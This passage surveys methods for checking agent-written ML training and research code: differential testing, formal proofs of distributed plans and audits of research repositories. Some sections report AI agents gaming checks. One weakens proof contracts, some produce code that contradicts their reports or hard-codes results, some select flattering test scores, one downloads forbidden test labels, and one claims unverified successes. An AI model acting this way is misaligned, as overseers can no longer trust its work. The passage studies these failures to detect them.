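One remedy is to write the program twice and compare the results. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, trained a small language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once in PyTorch and once in numbat, a framework that shares no code with it. Both programs gave the untrained model a loss of 3.672389, and over 42 later evaluations on text kept out of training, their losses differed by 0.134% on average. Making the two programs agree exposed 17 faults that testing each one separately had missed. The most damaging was a mismatch in how the programs formatted the text before training, which changed the loss by 0.15, roughly 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults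 did.

Coding agents make a second implementation much easier to write, but comparing two programs is a useful check only if they fail differently. Tran and Dang cite an old experiment in which separately written programs made some of the same mistakes. Two versions written by the same language model could rest on the same wrong assumption, as could an agent's code and its tests.

### ForgeTrain: an agent that first copies its reference

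General frameworks such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM support many models and chips, but this flexibility makes them slower. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent write a separate training program, called an engine, for each combination of model and hardware. The agent starts from an empty repository and works without human involvement once the process is running.

First, the agent runs the chosen model in a trusted framework and records arrays of numbers from the forward and backward passes. For a model with half a billion weights, it records 522 arrays. The agent also writes the tests that the new engine must pass. ForgeTrain then freezes the recordings and the tests so that the agent can't change them while it writes the engine.

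In the next stage, the engine must reproduce every recorded array exactly. This is far more demanding than matching the loss, because two errors that cancel in the loss would still show up in the arrays between them. Adding the right numbers in the wrong order would also show up in the arrays. On one machine with eight GPUs, the engine that met this standard ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed.

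An exact match shows that the engine does what the reference did on the recorded inputs. It doesn't test code that those inputs never reach, so He and colleagues also want recordings of rare events, such as gradients that overflow or a restart from a saved state. An engine that matches the reference also reproduces any bugs in it. Of the 61 problems Plumbline found, 27 were in software that the tested frameworks depend on, mostly Megatron-LM and the packages that connect new models to it.

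Freezing the tests stops the agent from relaxing one that its engine fails, and a second agent looks for cheating, such as invented measurements or a smaller workload. But an agent also wrote the tests and chose what to record. If it forgot to record the optimizer's state, for instance, freezing the tests would preserve the omission.

### What remains of the guarantee after optimisation

Once the engine matches, the agent may rewrite it for speed by merging operations, changing the order of additions or replacing kernels. Most such changes alter the rounding, so the exact comparison no longer applies. The engine then has to match the reference only in training quality, which He and colleagues judge by the loss, the size of the gradients and the scores of the trained model.

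In all seven combinations of model and hardware, the final engine used the chips' computing capacity better than the reference framework did, by 4.7% to 33.2%. For the half-billion-weight model, one engine overtook Megatron-LM in speed after the agent had worked for about ten hours.

He and colleagues put three engines through long training runs and compared the resulting models with models that the reference frameworks had trained:

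| Model | Reference framework | Average score, reference | Average score, new engine | Largest difference on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | Megatron-LM | 53.16 | 53.84 | +1.78 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | MindSpeed | 38.90 | 38.22 | −4.71 |
| MiniCPM5 130M | PyTorch | 22.95 | 23.88 | +2.72 |

The averages are close and don't consistently favour either side, which rules out a fault that badly damages training. The middle row shows that smaller differences can barely affect the loss. After 48,000 steps, the two versions of the 1B model had losses of 1.3227 and 1.3226, yet the new engine's model scored 4.71 points lower on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 4.32 points lower on school mathematics.

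BBH has about 6,500 questions, so luck with the questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Two runs of the same correct framework might well differ that much because of randomness in training, but He and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Plumbline's noise floors serve this purpose. Without one, nobody can tell whether 4.71 points is ordinary variation or the effect of a small bug.

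The long runs also cover less than the speed results do. For the 0.5B and 1B models, the new engine took over only for the last phase of pretraining, starting from weights that both sides shared. The 130M engine completed a full training run, but it was slower than the one in the speed comparison, using 24.9% of the chips' capacity instead of 30.6%. The 0.5B engine did its long run without the agent's custom kernels. Those kernels raise its use of capacity from 41.66% to 44.13%.

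At least one fault probably appeared after the exact stage. The first accepted change listed for the 0.5B engine is a faster calculation of the loss, and the next repairs NaN values in that calculation and an error in the backward pass. He and colleagues don't explain where these faults came from, but the engine had matched its reference exactly just before these changes. A NaN is fairly easy to notice, though, unlike most silent bugs.

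Another of their experiments shows why an agent that optimises for speed needs a quality test. Without ForgeTrain's tests and instructions, the agent sped up a larger model by cutting the optimizer's precision from 32 to 16 bits. In Wen and colleagues' example, this kind of change kept 92% of the sampled weights from updating. The loss might have looked normal here too, and He and colleagues rightly refused to count the run as a verified gain.

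### TTrace: a bug that takes 4,000 steps to show

In *TTrace*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well the loss and gradients reveal a bug. Their system is now called nnTrace, and a newer version of the paper appears under that name at NeurIPS 2026. The team, which is not the one behind TrainCheck, trained a language model with a bug that someone had already found and fixed. Before a language model processes a token, it looks up a list of numbers for that token in a table. The program had split this table across several GPUs and, because of a wrong mask, fetched the wrong numbers for some tokens.

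With this bug, the loss and the overall size of the gradient stayed close to those of a correct run for thousands of steps. The loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. Developers often use a threshold of a few per cent, so a shorter run would have passed. ForgeTrain's 48,000-step comparison would very likely have caught the bug, but a brief trial after each code change might not.

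TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It runs the same single training step on several GPUs and on one GPU, where far less can go wrong, and compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of every component. In the first few layers, the error was about 100 times the size of a rounding error. The later layers worked correctly and absorbed much of it, which helps explain why it had so little effect on the loss.

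To set its tolerances, TTrace runs the single-GPU program twice, changing the inputs by roughly one rounding error the second time. The difference between the two runs at each layer shows how much difference to expect from rounding alone. A component that differs much more than this is probably faulty. To find where an error starts, TTrace then gives each component the same fresh inputs in both programs, so an error in one component can't spread to the next.

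TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that Jiang and colleagues had reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. The team collected the known bugs to test TTrace, so its detection rate on them is not an estimate of the share of bugs it would catch in general.

Tolerances based on noise still let small faults through. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that numerical closeness is an ambiguous test and gives an example from ByteDance. During training on about a thousand GPUs, a timing error in one kernel corrupted a few rows of the token table on a single GPU. The loss changed by only 0.00001 in the next step. A gradient alert eventually went off, and experts then spent five days looking for the cause without finding it.

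OpGuard compares fingerprints of the numbers at each layer in two runs and reports the first place where they differ. Engineers have to fix the random seeds, the order of the data and the order of additions, but Zhou and colleagues found this possible more often than they had expected, even between different frameworks. ByteDance has used the system to diagnose 20 production bugs. Exact comparison therefore seems the better choice wherever it is possible, and Plumbline uses it for most parts of a run. It isn't possible for an engine like ForgeTrain's after optimisation, because the agent has deliberately changed the order of additions. Engineers could check such an engine by applying tolerances like TTrace's to every layer, which would be stricter than comparing the loss.

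TTrace needs a version of the model that fits on one GPU, and it can't detect a bug that the single-GPU program shares or one that appears only after many training steps. It also tests only the settings and numbers of the run it checks. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses mathematical proof to compare a plan for training on many GPUs with the plan for one.

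## TrainVerify: proving that a distributed training plan is correct

TrainVerify's proofs cover every possible input, not just the numbers in one run. Lu and colleagues built it for engineers who must take a model that would be correct on one imaginary GPU of unlimited size and split it across thousands of real ones. They searched the bug reports and code changes of three training frameworks and found 79 bugs caused specifically by this splitting.

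TrainVerify represents both versions as graphs. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix product or a transfer between GPUs, and each edge is an array of numbers that passes from one operation to the next. The graphs cover a full training step, including the gradients, the optimizer's update and the reported metrics. If f is the function that the single-GPU graph computes and g is the function that the distributed graph computes, the claim to prove is

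g(x) = f(x) for every input x

The distributed version holds its arrays in pieces, so "equal" means that each array in the first graph matches its reassembled pieces in the second. The pieces may need to be joined end to end or added up, or they may each be a copy of the whole array. TrainVerify records which case applies to each array.

By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but these graphs are an easier case because they have a fixed number of steps and use only about 40 kinds of operation.

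### A matrix product on two devices

Suppose A is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of their product is 1 · 5 + 2 · 7 = 19. To share the work, device 1 takes the first column of A and the first row of B, and device 2 takes the rest. For this entry, device 1 computes 5 and device 2 computes 14. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial results and gives both devices the total, 19.

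Now suppose the plan contains a second all-reduce, perhaps because two modules each include one. Both devices already hold 19, so adding their values again gives 38. The same mistake on eight GPUs caused the eightfold gradients that Wen and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

TrainVerify does this calculation with symbols. If the entries involved are a₁ and a₂ from A and b₁ and b₂ from B, the three results are:

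single device: a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

two devices, one all-reduce: (a₁b₁) + (a₂b₂)

two devices, two all-reduces: 2 · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

TrainVerify then checks whether any values make the distributed result differ from the single-device one. It does this with Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. For the plan with one all-reduce, Z3 proves that no values make the results differ, so the plan is correct. For the plan with two, Z3 can return a counterexample, such as setting all four symbols to 1, which gives 4 instead of 2.

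A numerical test would nearly always catch this bug too, but it would need a tolerance for rounding error. TrainVerify works with symbols, which avoids rounding, so it needs no tolerance and can't miss a fault just because it is small.

### How the proof scales to large models

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, and its vectors have 16,384 entries. No solver could handle the formula for the whole model, so TrainVerify makes the problem smaller in two ways.

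TrainVerify first cuts both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs agree and tries to prove that the outputs agree. This assumption lets it check the stages in parallel, without waiting for the earlier ones to be proved, but the overall proof is valid only if every stage succeeds.

It then shrinks the arrays. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, so checking a few entries is enough. The sum in each product must keep at least two terms, because with one term there would be no addition to check. A sum of 16,384 terms split over eight GPUs can therefore shrink to 16 terms, two on each.

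Lu and colleagues prove that equality on the small arrays implies equality on the full-size ones, as long as each operation repeats one formula at regular intervals. A few operations don't fit this pattern, including attention masks and the step that picks experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The preprint's appendix describes special rules for these.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
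|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

All of this ran on one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Nine hours is short compared with weeks of training, but too long for an agent that needs feedback after every edit. The agent could instead check a small plan, such as the one for Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, which took less than 18 seconds to verify.

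### Which bugs it caught

Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on faulty plans by recreating 14 real bugs from the three frameworks. TrainVerify rejected all 14 plans, each within a minute. It rejected four of them before it needed the solver, because their operations were in an impossible order or produced arrays of the wrong shape. The team picked the 14 bugs from the categories that TrainVerify covers, so the result doesn't show what share of all distributed-training bugs it would catch.

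One bug from Megatron-LM is much like the averaging bug. When several GPUs shared one long text, the code multiplied the loss by the number of those GPUs to cancel a later division. When a certain option was on, the code divided by the number of tokens instead, but it still multiplied by the number of GPUs. With two GPUs per text, the gradients were therefore twice as large as they should have been. Users and developers took ten days to reproduce the problem and find the cause. TrainVerify detects it at the first weight whose gradient it compares.

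TrainVerify also exposed new faults in nnScaler, the Microsoft framework it works with. In one, the program split a text between GPUs without splitting the table of word positions to match, so each GPU treated its piece as the start of the text.

### What the proof takes for granted

TrainVerify uses the single-device model as the specification and assumes it is correct. If the model's author defined a layer but forgot to call it, a distributed plan that also leaves the layer out will pass. nnScaler produces both the single-device and the distributed plan, so if it misreads the model's code, the same error could appear in both.

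The second assumption is that arithmetic is exact. Wen and colleagues found a program in which bf16 rounding erased most weight updates. In exact arithmetic every update takes effect, so TrainVerify would approve a plan under which most weights never change.

Finally, the proof covers only the plan, not the code that runs. nnScaler generates the training program from the same graph, but TrainVerify doesn't check that program, the GPU kernels, the communication libraries or the handling of memory. A plan and its program can differ. TrainVerify found that some gradient arrays in the nnScaler graph had no operation producing them, but the generated program was unaffected because PyTorch accumulates gradients by itself. A program could also be wrong even though its plan is correct.

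Lu and colleagues wrote part of the graph themselves. nnScaler computes the overall size of the gradient in code outside the graph, so they inserted an equivalent version. They also reduced the optimizer to a simple local update. BLOOM's copies diverged because of a clipping error inside an optimizer, so a proof of this kind might well have missed the error.

Federated learning raises a different difficulty, because it usually has no single-device equivalent. There is one exception. If every client takes exactly one gradient step on all of its data, then averaging by record count gives the same result as one step on the pooled data:

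Σ (n_k / n) · (w − η · ∇L_k(w)) = w − η · ∇L(w)

Here L_k is the average loss on client k's data and L is the average over all records. The averaging bug breaks this equation, so TrainVerify's method could in principle detect the bug. But clients normally take many steps between rounds, so even a correct federated program computes something different from ordinary training.

### Entangle: recovering the single-GPU answer

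In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) present Entangle, a related tool they developed after several such bugs turned up at ByteDance. Entangle accepts a distributed model if simple operations, such as rearranging, joining and adding arrays, can recover the single-GPU outputs from the distributed ones. It works through the single-GPU graph one operation at a time and applies rewriting rules. One rule is that multiplying two stacked blocks by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each block and stacking the products. If Entangle can't recover an output, it reports the operation where it failed, which helps locate the bug.

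If Entangle accepts a model, it returns the recipe for recovering the outputs, which a user can inspect as evidence. Entangle's guarantee depends on the rules, which people write by hand from PyTorch's documentation and mathematical definitions. Entangle can reject a correct program, such as one that merges several operations into a faster one, although Wang and colleagues encountered no false alarms.

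Entangle was tested on nine real bugs, including one it had found. In one of the nine, a program had split a model's expert weights between GPUs when each GPU needed a full copy. With inputs X₁ and X₂ and weights A₁ and A₂, the program computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂ but never X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. The arrays kept their expected shapes, so a shape check would have missed the bug. Checking one layer split two ways took less than two minutes for every model, but most of these checks covered only the forward pass.

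Entangle's definition of correctness can let a missing sum through. In the matrix example, suppose the plan contains no all-reduce, so device 1 ends with 5 and device 2 with 14. Addition is one of the permitted operations, so Entangle can add the two numbers to recover 19, and it accepts the plan. To prevent this, the user has to state that each device should already hold the total. Three of the nine bugs were missing sums, and the same proof method exposed them only because the user had stated an expectation of this kind.

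*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) also uses rewriting, but to compare implementations of a model in different frameworks, and it finds new rewrite rules during the proof. This method would suit an agent that ports a model from one framework to another.

### TrustedCode: a model that writes its own contracts

Those tools start from a trusted reference. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove generated Python code correct without one. Claude Sonnet 4 translates a Python function into WhyML, a language designed for verification, and adds contracts, which state what the function requires and guarantees. An automatic prover then checks the translated code against the contracts. If the proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to ten times.

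Danial and Khan tested ten small functions. Those with simple if-else statements needed an average of 1.5 attempts, those with for-loops 4, and those with while-loops 5.5. The only reported failure was bubble sort, a standard sorting exercise. About half of the model's difficulties came from its lack of knowledge of the verification libraries, so a newer model would probably do better.

The success rate is hard to interpret because the same model writes the contracts and may change them during repairs. When a proof fails, the model can correct the code or weaken the contract, and either change can make the proof pass. Danial and Khan observed that the model "reverts to the simplest specification option" when it can't prove a complex guarantee. For an averaging function, it might guarantee only that the result lies between the lowest and highest client values, and the prover would then accept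 the averaging bug.

The translation is a second weak point. The user will run the Python code, but the proof is about the WhyML version, and TrustedCode never compares the two. For a function that sums an array, the version that finally passed used recursion instead of a loop, which may well be equivalent. For binary search, the model replaced Python's floating-point numbers with real numbers and then with integers, which could matter depending on what the numbers were for. Running both versions on a few hundred inputs would catch most bad translations with little effort.

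Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, avoid both problems. They give the model a fixed specification and have it write the code and the proof together in a verifiable language. They also check for tricks such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Models from 2025 solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates are probably well out of date, since success on an older set of Dafny proofs had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

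Their tasks are mostly single functions, but parts of training code now exist in Lean too. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets a programmer define a network and a training loop in Lean much as in PyTorch. George and colleagues prove that the backward pass computes the right gradient for any supported network, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is right. Array shapes are part of the program's types, so Lean rejects a mismatch before the program runs. The same program can use exact numbers for a proof and 32-bit arithmetic for execution, which, unlike TrainVerify's method, makes rounding visible. George and colleagues explicitly mark the fast GPU kernels as unverified.

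*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) covers the theory of two older kinds of network. None of this work proves that a complete training system written by an agent is correct.

### The specification gap

Suppose an agent proves that its aggregation code meets a one-line specification: the result must equal Σ n_k · w_k / Σ n_k for all client weights w_k and all positive counts n_k. The proof would rule out the averaging bug completely, which none of the log heuristics or sanity checks could do.

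However, the theorem holds for whatever numbers reach the function, even if the clients send their number of batches instead of records, or if a client lies. If the clinic in the first section's example reports 9,000 records instead of 100, its share of the average rises from 10% to 91% and the result moves from 0.26 to 0.75, but the code still meets its specification. And if the user needed a model that works equally well at every site, weighting by record count may have been the wrong method.

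*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) names the two sides of this gap. Computational verification shows that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. Semantic verification would show that the output is right about the world, for instance that a diagnosis is correct. Koomullil doesn't attempt it because it would require a formal description of the world. (Helmsman uses "semantic verification" differently, to mean an agent's reading of a log.) By Koomullil's definitions, a proof that the server weights clients by record count is computational, while showing that the user needed that weighting would be semantic.

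Koomullil's certificates are Lean proofs that come with a list of everything they assume, so a reader can reject an assumption without having to find it first. A reader can't tell from the list whether the theorem is the one the user needed. An experiment with an agent working on files suggests how much this can matter. Before each action, Lean checked that the action satisfied a set of written rules. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected in the experiment, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The remaining third got through because the rules didn't cover them, not because a proof was faulty.

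A proof can also leave out the part most likely to be wrong. *Correct orchestration of Federated Learning generic algorithms* (2023) used a model checker, a tool that explores a system's possible states, to verify two general federated algorithms, one with a central server and one without. The researchers built the formal models by hand from Python code and did not model the machine learning inside the functions the algorithms call. If one of those functions ignored the record counts, the proof would still succeed.

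The standard reply, and a good one, is that somebody always has to decide what a program should do, and a short specification is easier to review than a long program. A doctor who can't read code could understand the averaging formula and object to it. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. One of their tasks asks for a program that adds two binary numbers, and the specification requires little more than that the value of the result equal the sum of the two values. A reviewer doesn't have to follow how the program carries digits.

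A careless reader could misread even this specification, because it puts the units digit first. Someone who writes 01 for one and adds it to itself expects 10. Under the specification, 01 means two, so a correct program may return 001, which is four with the units first but one in the usual order. Working through one small example by hand would reveal the mistake.

The reply is weaker when the specification is long. Bursuc and colleagues found that some existing specifications repeat the algorithm, so reviewing them is no easier than reviewing the code. A few others were so incomplete that a trivial program satisfied them. TrainVerify's specification is an entire model. As Wang and colleagues point out, a single-GPU version is easier to get right because its author doesn't have to think about communication between GPUs, but it can still contain silent bugs. torchtest2 can check a small single-device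 model in about a second. An engineer could use it to look for unused layers and mixed-up examples, then use TrainVerify to show that splitting the model across 8,192 GPUs adds no errors to the plan.

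## Agent-written research: code that reproduces its numbers but not its claims

An AI agent that does research usually produces a program and a report that describes the method and results. The report can serve as a specification for the program, but the same agent wrote both, and they don't always match. A program can train normally and give the same accuracy every time while using a different method from the one in the report.

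In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in repositories of code, results and documentation released by the automated research system described in *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of the 188 repositories. Most of the others lacked data or trained weights needed for an audit, so the results may not hold for the full collection.

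### Comparing the report with the code

Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, an auditing tool that uses the language model GPT-5.4 and works in two stages. In the static audit, which doesn't run any code, ReAgent lists the claims in the report with the method, dataset, settings and result for each. It then finds the code that should implement each claim and compares the two.

In the dynamic audit, ReAgent runs the experiments and compares the results with the reported ones. It may fix a file path but may not change the method. It also separates wrong results from experiments it couldn't run properly. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. But the file that should have held the model's weights was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation. It therefore recorded the claim as blocked, not as a mismatch.

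To evaluate ReAgent, the researchers had to determine which of the 96 repositories were faulty. Three Claude models searched the code for problems. Three of the researchers then checked every problem the models proposed and inspected the repositories where the models had found none. They concluded that 28 repositories (29%) had at least one problem that a static audit should find.

| Problem | Cases |
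|---|---|
| The code uses a substantially different method from the one described | 10 |
| Test data or labels leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| The code doesn't use the settings given in the report | 4 |
| A method in the report is missing from the code | 4 |
| A module exists but has no effect when the program runs | 1 |
| The results are typed into the code, not computed | 1 |
| Other, such as missing dependencies or exposed passwords | 6 |

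The first six rows add up to only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories was counted only for a problem in the last row, and a problem of that kind doesn't necessarily contradict any claim.

One of the ten repositories with the wrong method was meant to estimate how much a treatment helps each patient. According to the report, the agent had cut the error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 by giving the model an extra input, the estimated chance that a patient receives the treatment. The code instead added one based on a model that predicts outcomes with and without treatment. It ran without trouble, so running it wouldn't have revealed the difference.

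The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 repositories, but eight of those (24%) had code that contradicted their claims. Of the 63 repositories that failed to reproduce, often for practical reasons such as missing data, 20 (32%) had the same problem. This difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small, so successful reproduction was very weak evidence that the code matched the report.

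The rate was lower at a 2026 conference where agents checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report that only three of 48 successful checks needed an explanation or repair. But the conference authors had stated beforehand what their code could reproduce, and the auditors excused declared limitations. The comparison suggests that asking authors what their code is meant to do prevents some disputes, but it doesn't show that the code at this conference was better.

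### How often the auditor was right

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent's static audit with OpenAI's Codex and an adapted version of an earlier auditing method. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts below were calculated from their published percentages.

| Auditor | Faulty repositories flagged | Sound repositories flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 75 of 96 (78%) |
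| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 40 of 96 (42%) |
| Earlier method | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | 30 of 96 (31%) |

ReAgent's 78% accuracy is only seven percentage points better than the 71% (68 of 96) an auditor would get by approving every repository. Its verdicts are still useful. A repository that passed had a 9% chance of being faulty (5 of 57), compared with 29% before the audit. A flagged one had a 59% chance (23 of 39), so someone would have to check each flag. The earlier method flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so its flags were almost uninformative. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly reports that language models often reject correct code when comparing it with its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

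The static audit also flagged seven of the eight repositories that reproduced their numbers but contradicted their claims. However, Shen and colleagues counted any flag on a faulty repository as correct, whatever the reason for it. Since ReAgent also flagged almost a quarter of the sound repositories, it probably flagged some of the faulty ones for the wrong reason.

Naming the specific contradiction between a paper and its code is a harder test. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real contradictions, mostly in AI research, and the best of 22 models found 43 of them (46.7%). The models had most difficulty when the paper left out an important step in the code, because code is full of details that no paper mentions. In a sample of 20 papers, 88% of the contradictions GPT-5 reported were real, as were 95% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro reported. A contradiction reported by one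 of these models was therefore good evidence of a problem, but a report of no contradictions was weak evidence that the code matched the paper.

### Data leakage makes the log look better

Data leakage occurs when information about the test examples influences the model before the test. Suppose a model classifies 80% of new X-rays correctly, but 200 of its 1,000 test images are copies of training images that it has memorised. Its test score is then

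0.8 · 80% + 0.2 · 100% = 84%

Log heuristics such as Helmsman's would miss this leak, because the loss falls as usual and accuracy rises slightly more than it should. A stricter rule about accuracy wouldn't help, because the leak makes the program more likely to pass. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select a version with the leak.

Leakage can also happen without any test image entering the training set. Shen and colleagues include the case in which an agent uses test results to choose the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Suppose an agent trains the model with 20 seeds, each model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes on 500 test images are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.8 · 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will be about 83.3% on average.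 If the agent publishes only that seed, anyone who reruns the program can get 83.3% again. On new X-rays, the model would still score 80%. (Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the gain would usually be smaller.)

Automated research systems do something similar when they choose which experiments to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification task that neither could have seen. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose to report experiments with high test scores, even when the training or validation results were poor.

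Keeping the test answers away from the agent prevents much of this, but only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that had to predict how mutations affect proteins. The system downloaded the held-out test data from the internet, although it had been instructed not to. An auditing agent traced some saved predictions to the download and identified the round in which it had happened. The researchers returned the system to an earlier state, blocked the relevant addresses and repeated the later rounds. They excluded another system, Kosmos, from the comparison on this task because it had also retrieved test labels online.

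### EviBound: requiring a record for every claim

Some agents claim results for which no record exists. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small machine-learning tasks. When the only check on the agent was prompts telling it to reflect on and criticise its work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of the claims.

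EviBound adds two gates. Before any code runs, the first requires a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the metrics it will record, with no placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second gate queries MLflow, a tool that records experiments, to confirm that the run exists, has finished and saved the required files. It can also check that the metrics fall within an agreed range. With both gates in place, seven of the eight tasks passed. The first gate blocked the other because its contract contained placeholders. All eight tasks took 26 minutes with the gates and 24 without.

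The sample is tiny, with eight tasks run once each. Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but the same agent might save a record in one run and not in another. The comparison is also unfair to the agent that had only prompts. Recording to MLflow was optional for that agent, yet if it completed a task without recording it, Chen counted the claim as false.

For a third version, which has only the second gate, Chen counts two of the eight tasks as false claims. But the gate rejected both, so neither would have reached a report. The results for this version are also inconsistent, with five verified tasks in one table and six in another.

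EviBound's gates check that evidence exists but don't check whether the code is correct. For one task, the only requirement is a readable file in a particular folder. A federated program with the averaging bug would pass if it finished and saved its metrics. So would a program that recorded an invented accuracy within the agreed range. EviBound still stops an agent from reporting 94.3% accuracy when it never saved a result, which is a useful minimum for any automated pipeline.

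### What an auditor can do with a full record

Queen and colleagues' DiscoveryAgent saves every request, result and version of the code, organised by step, so that an auditing agent can trace a claim to the analysis behind it.

To test this, they took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. A language model then had to find the altered claims. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it flagged with the share of flagged claims that had been altered. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that flags all 50 claims scores 0.67.

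The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but 0.268 with only the final report, missing most of the altered claims. Luo and colleagues found a smaller difference when their auditor looked for flaws in the research itself. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

The 0.965 measures a fairly narrow skill. Queen and colleagues altered the claims but left the code and records alone, so the evidence needed to correct each claim was always available. If the agent had computed an accuracy wrongly and reported it faithfully, the claim would have agreed with the record. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well auditors find errors in a research record, not whether the science is correct.

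The auditor did worse on the less organised records of two other systems. In one report, the researchers raised the reported share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary pointed to another file that held the true figure. In another report, they deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, although the evidence was spread across the records of several experiments. Using the same data for both is a form of leakage, so a reader of the altered report would have trusted a score that was probably too high.

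Auditing agents also seem to help people find errors. In a one-hour test with four reviewers per group, those who had an auditing agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for those who had only the paper and the code. But the first group could also consult the research records, so the difference isn't due to the agent alone.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research-agent systems. Although 83% had released their code, only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

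### Similar models make similar mistakes

When a language model wrote the code, a second model's approval is weaker evidence that the code is correct if both models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

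Multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for code, but in one experiment, programs written by coding agents also failed together more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study in which people had independently written the same missile-defence program, this time using coding agents with 23 different models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial 200 tests on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

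The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 is enough. If the given radius is 2.2, a program with this mistake incorrectly outputs that the points don't fit. A model that would have made the same mistake could easily approve this code in review.

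Voting among different programs can still correct individual programs' errors. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three by vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of the failures. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of the groups.

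A reviewing model from another company may also help, although the evidence is thin. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify all the records of Claude's reviews. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared misconceptions, because the model that wrote the original text didn't make them.

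Whether a similar model's review counts as independent evidence therefore depends on the kind of mistake. If the report describes an average weighted by record counts but the code computes an unweighted one, a similar model can notice the mismatch. But if the agent wrongly believes that FedAvg weights all clients equally, and writes only "we use FedAvg" in its report, a reviewer with the same belief would not notice the mistake.

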